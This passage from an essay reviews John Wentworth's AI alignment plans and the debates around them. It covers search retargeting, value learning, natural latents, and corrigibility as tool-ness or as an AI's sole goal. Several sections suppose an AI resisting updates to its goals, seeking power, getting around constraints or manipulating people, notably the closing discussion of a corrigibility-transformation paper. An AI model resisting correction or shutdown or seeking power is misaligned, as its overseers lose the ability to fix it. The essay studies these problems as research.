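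This would do little harm if people wanted either A or B, but the danger is that they want neither. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and isn't sure what the colour is. The AI is uncertain about human preferences, as its designers intended, but more evidence will only teach it the colour. Corrigibility is supposed to protect people in cases like this, where the designers got the goal wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes the case harder to dismiss, since even complete knowledge of people's behaviour needn't lead the AI to their values.

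Wentworth reread MIRI's results and found them unimpressive. As he saw it, people had tried a few hacks that hadn't worked. He considered fully updated deference the only real barrier among the results, and thought it mostly showed that researchers had assumed the wrong type signature for the agent. Even so, he expected it to defeat most people's first idea for achieving corrigibility. When a commenter asked whether he now expected advanced AI not to maximize expected utility, he guessed that a corrigible AI would still maximize something, though perhaps not over the interface between it and its operator, and he was very unsure what. He had no working design, so his only reason for optimism was that few people had tried. MIRI proposed research on corrigibility in 2014 and still considered it hard in 2025, when it published *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*.

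### Retargeting the search

Whichever target developers choose, they need a method for giving it to the AI. Wentworth had proposed one earlier in 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Many alignment proposals involved complicated training schemes that would work better with good interpretability tools, and Wentworth argued that developers with such good tools could skip the schemes.

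The proposal rests on two assumptions. One is that the AI thinks in natural abstractions, so that people can recognize its concepts. The other is that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the AI, which can look for ways to achieve many different goals. Developers would then take three steps:

1. Identify the AI's internal concept of the chosen target, such as human values or the user's intent.
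2. Identify the search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it works towards that concept.

If this worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained AI will pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue, but it would leave the outer alignment problem of choosing the right target. Wentworth admitted that he wouldn't want to try the basic version on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Developers would probably have to repeat the retargeting throughout training and write the target in the AI's own "language" instead of finding it ready-made. He guessed that the user's intent or human mimicry would be easier to express in that language than human values.

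Rohin Shah doubted that there would be a search process to retarget. He thought this was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments. Search also takes a lot of computation. A model that can do $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in whatever came up with those plans, and changing the goal of the final comparison may not help much.

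Wentworth replied that the shortcuts a search relies on often don't depend on the goal. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls, is a useful estimate of how far there is to go, and the same method works for any other destination in the maze. He also gave the example of an acquaintance who, within a couple of years, had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad by Christmas and built a prototype of an office. He argued that something in that person's head must accept new goals easily.

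Shah asked which part of the system sets those goals, and why training wouldn't build one fixed goal into it. Wentworth answered that a good search process calls itself on smaller problems. Developers would replace only the outermost goal, and the AI would go on setting its own subgoals. Shah accepted that an AI could be built this way, but still expected real systems to be more specialized, with search playing a smaller part. Shah also objected that, however the AI is built, retargeting can't use the partial information that poor interpretability tools provide, while some of the complicated schemes can. In debate, for example, where two AIs argue in front of a human judge, one could point out that the other seems to be thinking about making pathogens.

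Another commenter illustrated the same worry about specialization with the chess program Stockfish, which searches through moves with help from shortcuts that are only good for winning. If you asked it to have as many pawns as possible, its tables of solved endgames would be useless. A retargeted AI might therefore pursue human values much less competently than it pursued its old goal. Someone else replied that this would be fine as long as developers retargeted all the powerful AIs, so that none had to compete with a more efficient rival. That would be hard to ensure when many companies build AI.

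Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, supported the general approach and expected it to work for systems in which programmers build the search process themselves. He raised four problems that even a perfect search process would leave unsolved. Someone has to decide which concepts the AI should value and how much. Those concepts will run into edge cases as the AI learns more or considers plans unlike anything it has seen. A young AI may not have learned the right concepts yet, so it has to be kept safe until it does. The AI's own intentions may be especially hard to find, because researchers can't show it a picture of an intention and watch which neurons respond.

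### The plan without a named target

*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) starts with the same step as the original, resolving the confusions about agency and abstraction, but the aim is now to make interpretability reliable. The second step is to look through the AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target and then retarget the search. Wentworth doesn't say what the target should be. Human values, the goal of the 2021 plan, are now one possible target.

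Corrigibility appears in two places, but not as the goal in either. Wentworth lists it among the problems to tackle after a hoped-for "grand theorem", which would show that certain structures in brains and in neural networks line up with the same structures in the world. He also recommends it as one of two topics for other researchers to work on in the meantime. He thought the full problem probably required understanding abstraction, but that people could already look for a kind of goal that gets around what he called MIRI's impossibility results. A commenter who knew much of MIRI's work couldn't think of any results that fit that description.

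The plan now depended heavily on interpretability. Wentworth had given a 40% chance that the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks within a year or two of the 2022 update. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated worlds by mid-2022, but his attempts in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, basically failed. His search for "local" abstractions in an image-generating network went quite well. Neither experiment involved a concept nearly as complicated as human values or corrigibility.

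### A reply to unidentifiability

Wentworth also returned to the difficulty that value learning had faced from the beginning. He wrote that theorists tend to start with the idea of finding a part of the world that is well described as an agent, inferring its goal by the usual Bayesian methods and then optimizing for that goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is an example. He had once tested a very simple related idea on *E. coli*, using equations that biologists had fitted to its chemotaxis, the way it steers towards food.

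The test looked for a naive Bayes model, one of the simplest ways to reason from evidence. Imagine several unreliable earthquake sensors. Each one adds a certain amount to the total evidence for an earthquake if it goes off and subtracts some if it doesn't. A system that receives data $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and computes $f(x)$ contains such a model if, for each possible state of the world $\theta$, there are functions $G_\theta$ and $g_{\theta i}$ and a constant $c_\theta$ with

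$$G_\theta(f(x)) = c_\theta + \sum_i g_{\theta i}(x_i)$$

for all data $x$. Since $f$ is known, the equation is linear in everything that isn't, which made the test practical. But the result was numerically unstable, meaning that tiny changes in the input produced large changes in the answer. This happens when the equations barely constrain the solution. For instance, $x + y = 2$ and $x + 1.0001y = 2.0001$ give $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, but changing the last number to $2.0002$ gives $x = 0$ and $y = 2$. Wentworth concluded that the match between the bacterium and the model was badly underspecified.

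Setting $G_\theta$ equal to $c_\theta$ everywhere and every $g_{\theta i}$ to zero also solves the equation, whatever the system. A commenter had pointed this out when Wentworth first described the method, and Wentworth agreed that the method needed further assumptions but didn't know which were right. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner, this solution fits everything because it ignores its input. The *E. coli* test was a single toy example of searching for beliefs, not goals, but it suggests that looking inside a system doesn't remove the ambiguity unless you know what you are looking for.

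Wentworth took this to mean that the usual formulations leave out constraints that people rely on when they see something as an agent. He suggested that the variables in an agent's world model must correspond to real things in its surroundings; the pointers problem is the problem of finding that correspondence. He also thought that only some structures count as "things", and that agents must be among them. He said researchers didn't yet know the full list of constraints.

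This is consistent with the theorem, since it proposes candidates for the extra assumptions that the theorem shows are needed, but it doesn't state them precisely or prove that they are enough. The first candidate also seems to be the wrong kind of assumption. In the cake example, the woman can have the same accurate picture of cake and fruit whichever of the four accounts is true, so requiring her model to match the world rules out none of them. That requirement would help more in the poker example, by showing which variable in Alice's reasoning stands for the cards, but somebody must still say which part of her reasoning counts as a goal and which as a mistake.

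### How accurate does the target have to be?

An AI's concept of the target will never match the human one perfectly. Wentworth argued that this is harmless if the error is small everywhere. Let $U(x)$ be the true value of an outcome $x$ and $V(x)$ the AI's version of it, with $|U(x) - V(x)| \le \varepsilon$ for every $x$. Let $x^*$ be the truly best outcome and $\hat{x}$ the one that the AI picks because $V$ is highest there. Then

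$$U(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; V(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; V(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; U(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because the AI prefers $\hat{x}$ to $x^*$. If the error is never more than 0.05, the AI's choice is at most 0.1 worse than the best possible one, however powerful the AI is. The loss can reach 0.1 if, for example, two outcomes are truly worth 0.8 and 0.7 and the AI values both at 0.75, because it may then pick the worse one.

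The mathematics is sound, but requiring the estimate to be within $\varepsilon$ everywhere is a strong condition. The oak owner's estimate is off by 0.9 for a dying tree with painted leaves, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.9. The guarantee is then a loss of no more than 1.8, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate is good for nearly all the oaks the owner will ever see, but this doesn't help because the AI searches for the exceptions.

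Wentworth's reason for thinking such robust definitions exist came from information theory. Suppose an engineer tries to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio by ensuring that the signal has zero correlation with the secrets. A spy may still recover them from more complicated statistical patterns. If the signal and the secrets instead have zero mutual information, a measure that covers every statistical pattern, no spy, however clever, can learn anything about the secrets from the signal. Mutual information is a good example of a robust definition, but it is a mathematical quantity to begin with, and it's much less clear that corrigibility or human values has a definition of that kind.

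A commenter on the 2022 update had already explained why they might not. An AI could learn the concept of a tree well and still disagree with people about whether a palm is a tree, or how many trees make a forest. This hardly matters for most purposes, but the commenter worried that alignment is different, because whether an AI accidentally kills everyone might depend on such borderline cases. Wentworth answered that concepts are clusters, summarized by things like their average and spread, and that it is a mistake to think of them as definitions with sharp edges. The commenter replied that the clusters would still shift a little with the training data, and that an AI has to draw boundaries somewhere in order to act. The commenter also suspected that concepts with many dimensions have especially large boundaries. This has some support from geometry, since the outer 1% of a ball's radius contains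 about 3% of its volume in three dimensions but more than 99.99% in a thousand. Real concepts aren't uniform balls, so this shows only that borderline cases could be very common.

Human values may be worse than trees in this respect. A commenter on the 2023 version pointed out that "flourishing" partly means whatever the speaker approves of, so an AI told to maximize it has to know what that person would approve of in situations nobody has faced. Wentworth replied that a theory of meaning can refer to someone's goals without spelling them out, and that he wouldn't aim an AI directly at such a definition of flourishing. The commenter agreed that an AI could understand the word without the details, but said it would still need them to maximize flourishing.

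## What became of the target (2024–2026)

In 2021 Wentworth couldn't say what kind of object human values are. By the end of 2024 he had written that a model of agents had resolved his own most pressing confusions about the question. He developed the model with David Lorell, who works with him on natural abstraction. It starts from the fact that people are often wrong about what they value. They think they want something, try it, and find it disappointing.

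### Reward as evidence about values

*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) distinguishes adapting to something, as a muscle adapts to heavy loads, from learning about it, as a scientist does by correcting a picture of the world. When people say "I thought I wanted that", they talk as if they had a picture of their own values. But facts about how the world is don't settle how it should be, so it is unclear what could count as evidence for such a picture. Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward does, meaning the signals in the brain that make things feel good or bad. On this view reward is evidence about what people value, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature, and is not itself what they value.

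Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish:

1. Someone tries escamoles without knowing what they are and enjoys them. They conclude that escamoles are good.
2. They find out that escamoles are ant larvae, imagine them squirming and feel disgusted. They lower their estimate.
3. Someone tells them that escamoles are healthy. They already value health, so they raise the estimate without any new feeling of reward.
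4. They reflect that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths, which would have caused the disgust whatever their values were. They partly undo step 2.

Statisticians call the last step explaining away. Suppose the person is 80% sure that escamoles are good by their own values, and would feel disgust 90% of the time if they weren't. If they would feel it only 10% of the time when escamoles are good, the disgust should lower their confidence to

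$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

If the built-in aversion would cause disgust 80% of the time even when escamoles are good, the same calculation gives 0.78, and the disgust hardly matters.

This leaves open what is being estimated. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a follow-up from October 2024, compares values to a computer-generated object on a television screen. The object exists nowhere else, but viewers can still learn about it and be wrong about it, because a single object accounts for all the images much more briefly than a list of pixels would. Likewise, a person's values are whatever consistent valuation compactly describes their reward signals. If having a child permanently changes what feels rewarding, it makes sense to say that the parent's values changed. If someone who thought they would do anything for power finds that they hate mistreating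 people to get it, and always would have, only their beliefs about their values changed. And if half the screen turns blue, a viewer attributes it to the television rather than the object, as someone might attribute a sudden rush of pleasure to a drug rather than their values.

According to the follow-up, this rests on the empirical claim that reward signals compress in this way, and if they do not, there is no such thing as the person's values. Neither post tests the claim. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), the philosopher Sara Aronowitz disputes a simpler version of the idea, arguing that an account that identifies values with the brain's representations of reward is incomplete.

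### Whether this answers the theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't separate values from biases, so value learning needs assumptions that behaviour can't supply. The theory provides one by treating a particular signal inside the person as evidence about values. If an observer could read the reward signals of the woman who eats cake every evening, they would know whether cake feels good to her, and could rule out that she hates it or wants nothing. But they might still not know whether she prefers cake or would rather eat fruit and keeps giving in, because cake may taste just as good to her either way.

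To see the difficulty, let $r$ be the reward she feels, $v$ the part that reflects her values, and $h$ the part that comes from anything else, such as cravings or drugs:

$$r = v + h$$

If cake gives her a reward of 1, she may value it at 1 with no craving, or at −0.5 with a craving worth 1.5. Any $v$ fits if $h$ makes up the difference. The shortest description may well set $h$ to zero, which would count every craving as a value. Looking for a compact description works best for brief disturbances like a drug rush, which don't fit the rest of the pattern, and less well for a craving she has felt every evening of her life, which does.

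A commenter on the October post raised the related case of a drug that some people say hacks their reward system and others say they love. The commenter thought the difference was whether they liked the idea of themselves pursuing the drug, rather than whether they had correctly spotted bad data. The reply was that a person's model of the world includes themselves, so the theory can give "the drug" and "me pursuing the drug" separate values. That accommodates both kinds of drug user, but an AI trying to help them still has to decide which value to act on.

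Another commenter imagined losing all feelings of reward and receiving a device that could program them back in. Most people would presumably try to restore their old reactions, so their values would determine their rewards. The reply compared rewards to a company's database and remembered values to a backup copy. Engineers may restore a lost database from the backup, but the database is still the authority in normal operation. This is a reasonable account of normal operation, but an AI that could change what people find rewarding would take them out of it, and that is when it would matter most whether rewards or remembered values have authority.

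### Corrigibility as being a good tool

Wentworth and Lorell had also proposed, in *Corrigibility = Tool-ness* (2024), that something is corrigible exactly to the extent that it is useful to think of it as a tool. A good tool handles one part of a larger plan without disrupting the rest. A screwdriver that sprays flames is a bad tool, even if it turns screws well, because people often use screwdrivers in wooden buildings. Good tools also let the user see what is happening and change course. A drill that gives no feedback when the resistance suddenly rises will strip screws and crack wood.

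On this account, people still have to decide what they want, whereas an ambitious value learner is supposed to work that out for itself. A tool fills a well-defined gap in somebody's plan, so the plan has to exist first. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that nobody could simply ask a corrigible AI to solve alignment, because people are still too confused about the problem to break it down into such a plan.

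They left open what counts as a side effect, since that depends on how people usually divide up their plans. One commenter had been using a similar definition, in which the AI lists a plan's foreseeable effects and acts only through channels its operators have approved. The operators could then veto a plan that would boil the oceans. But explaining the plan also affects the operators, so the AI needs approved channels for that too, and the commenter's only suggestion was to build some in from the start. Another commenter objected that people may want a corrigible AI to do sweeping things that require deep reasoning about human wishes, and that some tool-like AIs might be hard to correct.

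### Instrumental goals all the way up

In January 2025, Wentworth and Lorell's *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* suggested why a tool might avoid doing damage as it works. It contrasts terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which serve some other goal. Someone who only cares about baking one chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if they have to go out for cocoa powder first, they will be careful not to wreck the oven in the process.

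A chef who bakes the cake for the good of a restaurant has to be more careful still. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so shouldn't waste ingredients or ruin tools. Other chefs are working too, so the eggs should go back where they can find them. Wentworth and Lorell noticed that this behaviour looks like corrigibility because it is predictable, has few side effects and keeps information easy for others to get at. They suggested building an AI whose highest goals are also of the instrumental kind. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for nearly every purpose in a restaurant. An AI that never got in the way of such widely useful subgoals might therefore stay out of nearly everyone's way, without having to learn what they ultimately value.

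Max Harms, a corrigibility researcher who posts as Raelifin, objected that the chefs cooperate because they want the same thing. He expected an AI with only instrumental goals to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that the AI would do this only where it didn't interfere with subgoals that many different aims share, and that it would make the robots easy for others to use. Harms found the clarified idea new and interesting, but he still thought that strict constraints would either paralyse an AI or be easy for it to get around. He would rather have an AI that notices when it may be leaving normal bounds and checks with the person it serves, whereas the restaurant scheme doesn't require such a person.

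Another commenter described a camping trip on which a friend played loud dance music in the middle of the night. The others thought it was harmless because nobody was within hundreds of metres, but the commenter was thinking of the squirrels and pigeons asleep in the trees. Someone else added that a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. These examples show the main gap in the proposal, which is that the constraints protect only those whose plans the AI takes into account, and something has to determine who they are. That may take much less information than a full account of human values, but it is still a question of value. The scheme also has trouble with war and law enforcement, where one side aims to frustrate the other's plans.

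The distinction between people's ends and their means also causes trouble for value learning. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix the two, whether people write them or an AI learns them. An AI that mistook money for an end in itself would have no reason to stop collecting it when doing so began to spoil the things people wanted money for.

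### Natural latents and the image editor

Whether the target is values or corrigibility, the plan needs a way to match an AI's concepts with human ones. Wentworth and Lorell's main tool for this is the natural latent, a summary that meets two conditions. Divide some system into parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$. A summary $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if

- the parts are independent of one another once you know it (mediation):

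$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda)$$

- you can work it out from the other parts if any one of them is missing (redundancy).

If you toss a coin with an unknown bias 2,000 times, in two batches of 1,000, the bias is approximately a natural latent because it meets two conditions. Once you know the bias, you can learn nothing more about one batch from the other. You can also estimate the bias from either batch, usually to within two or three percentage points. A complete record of the tosses meets the first condition but not the second, because neither batch contains the whole record.

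Together, the two conditions guarantee that an AI's summary determines a person's, even if the AI and the person think differently. Suppose two parts carry no information about each other once the AI's summary is known, and the person's summary can be worked out from either part alone. If the person's summary were still uncertain given the AI's, learning one part would reveal it and so give information about the other, which the first condition rules out. Wentworth considered it a major advance that the mathematics also works when the conditions hold only approximately, as they do for real objects.

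His standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time the only useful information left to a human, an alien or a superintelligence is the energy, the volume and the number of molecules. The example shows that some concepts depend on the world and very little on the mind, but it doesn't show whether "flourishing" is one of them.

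In late 2023 Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to put the theory into practice with an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network. If these latents matched human concepts better than existing methods did, a user could, for example, move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture. They tried the easiest and crudest approach at every step, hoping at least to learn from the failures, but the editor didn't work very well and they got little useful feedback from it. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". The result is weak evidence against the theory, since a rushed attempt might fail even if the theory is right, but the theory still had no practical success with concepts as complicated as a head.

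Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable. Wentworth kept working with image generators and thought that interpretability researchers in general were wrong to concentrate on language models, because he cares about physical humans and dogs. A pattern that links the words "human" and "dog" inside a language model is evidence about text, and researchers must do further work to learn what it implies about the world. One commenter answered that images are a mess of pixels, while in text much of the work of forming concepts is already done. Wentworth replied that this work is exactly what researchers need to understand. He has a point as far as his plan is concerned, because a target such as human welfare has to refer to people and not to sentences about them.

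Wentworth also became less optimistic during this period. In 2021 he had given his plan a better than even chance of working, largely because he expected the field to settle on the right questions and then speed up. By the end of 2024 he had mostly given up on that happening and put the probability of a good outcome at "definitely below 50%". He and Lorell estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to be on track.

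The time they had left depended on whether the new reasoning models would learn to improve themselves. Wentworth guessed that they wouldn't, which would leave about ten years, probably with a slump in AI within a year or two, though that slump didn't come. If the models could improve themselves, he expected only two or three years. People would then have to hand much of alignment research to AI, and he thought the limiting factor would be how well they themselves understood the problem.

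### A plan that still has no named target

*The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) kept the outline of the 2023 plan, so the target was still to be chosen from the AI's own concepts. Wentworth described natural latents as a foothold and said he was now looking for the next one. The theory specifies which information a high-level description has to contain, but not how a mind will represent that information or how to derive laws that connect the quantities, such as the gas laws. He knew even less about how networks come to store what they learn about the world.

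One commenter accepted that natural abstractions exist but thought the concepts needed to specify a target are exceptions. "Love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" may be natural for minds built like ours but not for an AI. The way people's values change as they learn and reflect may also depend on how their minds are built. The commenter suggested pointing the AI at coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) instead, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. But an AI wouldn't form that concept unless somebody taught it, and even then the commenter couldn't see how to aim a search at it. The commenter urged Wentworth to think much more concretely about which goal he wanted to give the AI. The criticism is fair, because the plan began with a definite target but hasn't had one since 2023.

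Another commenter thought that retargeting an AI to human values made no sense, because a mind's values are spread messily throughout it. Someone replied that people can easily imagine having different goals and make plans for them that are not much worse than their usual ones. So planning ability seems largely separate from goals, at least over short periods.

The critic agreed that, with enough neuroscience, it might be possible to edit someone to work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes. But the critic then imagined a person alone on an island for 50 years, edited at the start to spend much of that time on one problem in number theory. Sooner or later, the person would ask why they were doing this. Removing their ability to ask such questions would probably also remove their ability to solve the problem, since research depends on asking what is worth working on. After a few hours'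 thought, the critic was somewhat more hopeful about well-defined research problems, though not about human values. The example shows that an AI's ability to take on new tasks is poor evidence that anyone can give it a new permanent goal. It doesn't show that retargeting is impossible, since an AI may be built quite differently from a person.

### Values, corrigibility or both

Harms goes further than Wentworth by arguing that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. He defines a corrigible agent as one that cautiously treats itself as a flawed tool and focuses on giving its principal, the person it serves, the power to fix its mistakes. Such an AI makes its reasoning easy to inspect and asks for advice before doing anything irreversible. It looks after itself only because its principal has a use for it, so an order to shut down removes its reason to keep running.

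Harms begins by observing that most goals give a capable AI a reason to seek power. A few, such as wanting only to sleep, don't, but they make the AI useless, and a goal that differs slightly from one of them can again give it a reason to seek power. Corrigibility is meant to be a goal that conflicts with seizing power and still leaves the AI useful. One commenter complained that Harms's account amounted to "we'll know it when we see it". A short verbal definition does leave a lot to interpretation, including what it means to empower someone.

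*The limits of corrigibility*, an older post that supporters of value learning can cite in reply, argues that strong corrigibility requires an AI to work out human values in all but a few simple cases. This matters more as the AI becomes more powerful and its plans get longer. Manipulation is one example, since, as Steiner pointed out, an AI can't avoid it without knowing which influences people would reject. Conversely, Yudkowsky had argued that anyone who targets human values has to solve corrigibility, because people value it. If both arguments are right, choosing one target doesn't remove the need to solve the other.

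In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), evhub, a researcher at Anthropic, judged most of the language models of the time to be pretty well aligned, though he was still very worried about future systems. Asked to choose between the CEV of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, and that of a median human, he thought it would be close but would probably pick Claude. This is one expert's impression of how a model's values would develop, which nobody has observed, but it is some evidence that ordinary training can produce something close to human values.

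Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, asks in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* whether an AI needs human-like values to be safe. One alternative is motives that concern the AI's own conduct more than the results, such as an unwillingness to deceive people. He concedes that an AI that also has long-term aims may look for a way to pursue them that its scruples allow. Developers would also have to be sure that its motives carry over safely to situations it didn't meet in training, and he thinks this is harder the more alien those motives are. This difficulty is a reason to want an AI's values to be somewhat human even if nobody intends to let it optimize for them.

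*Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. It relies on the AI's predictions of how much reward it would get if it could prevent an update to its goal without any penalty. If the AI predicts a reward of 10 in that case, the corrigible version of the goal gives it 10 for accepting the update, so it gains nothing by resisting. In principle, developers could apply this to a goal of serving human values and keep the ability to correct it. They would still have to find a version of that goal worth starting from and recognize when it needed correcting.
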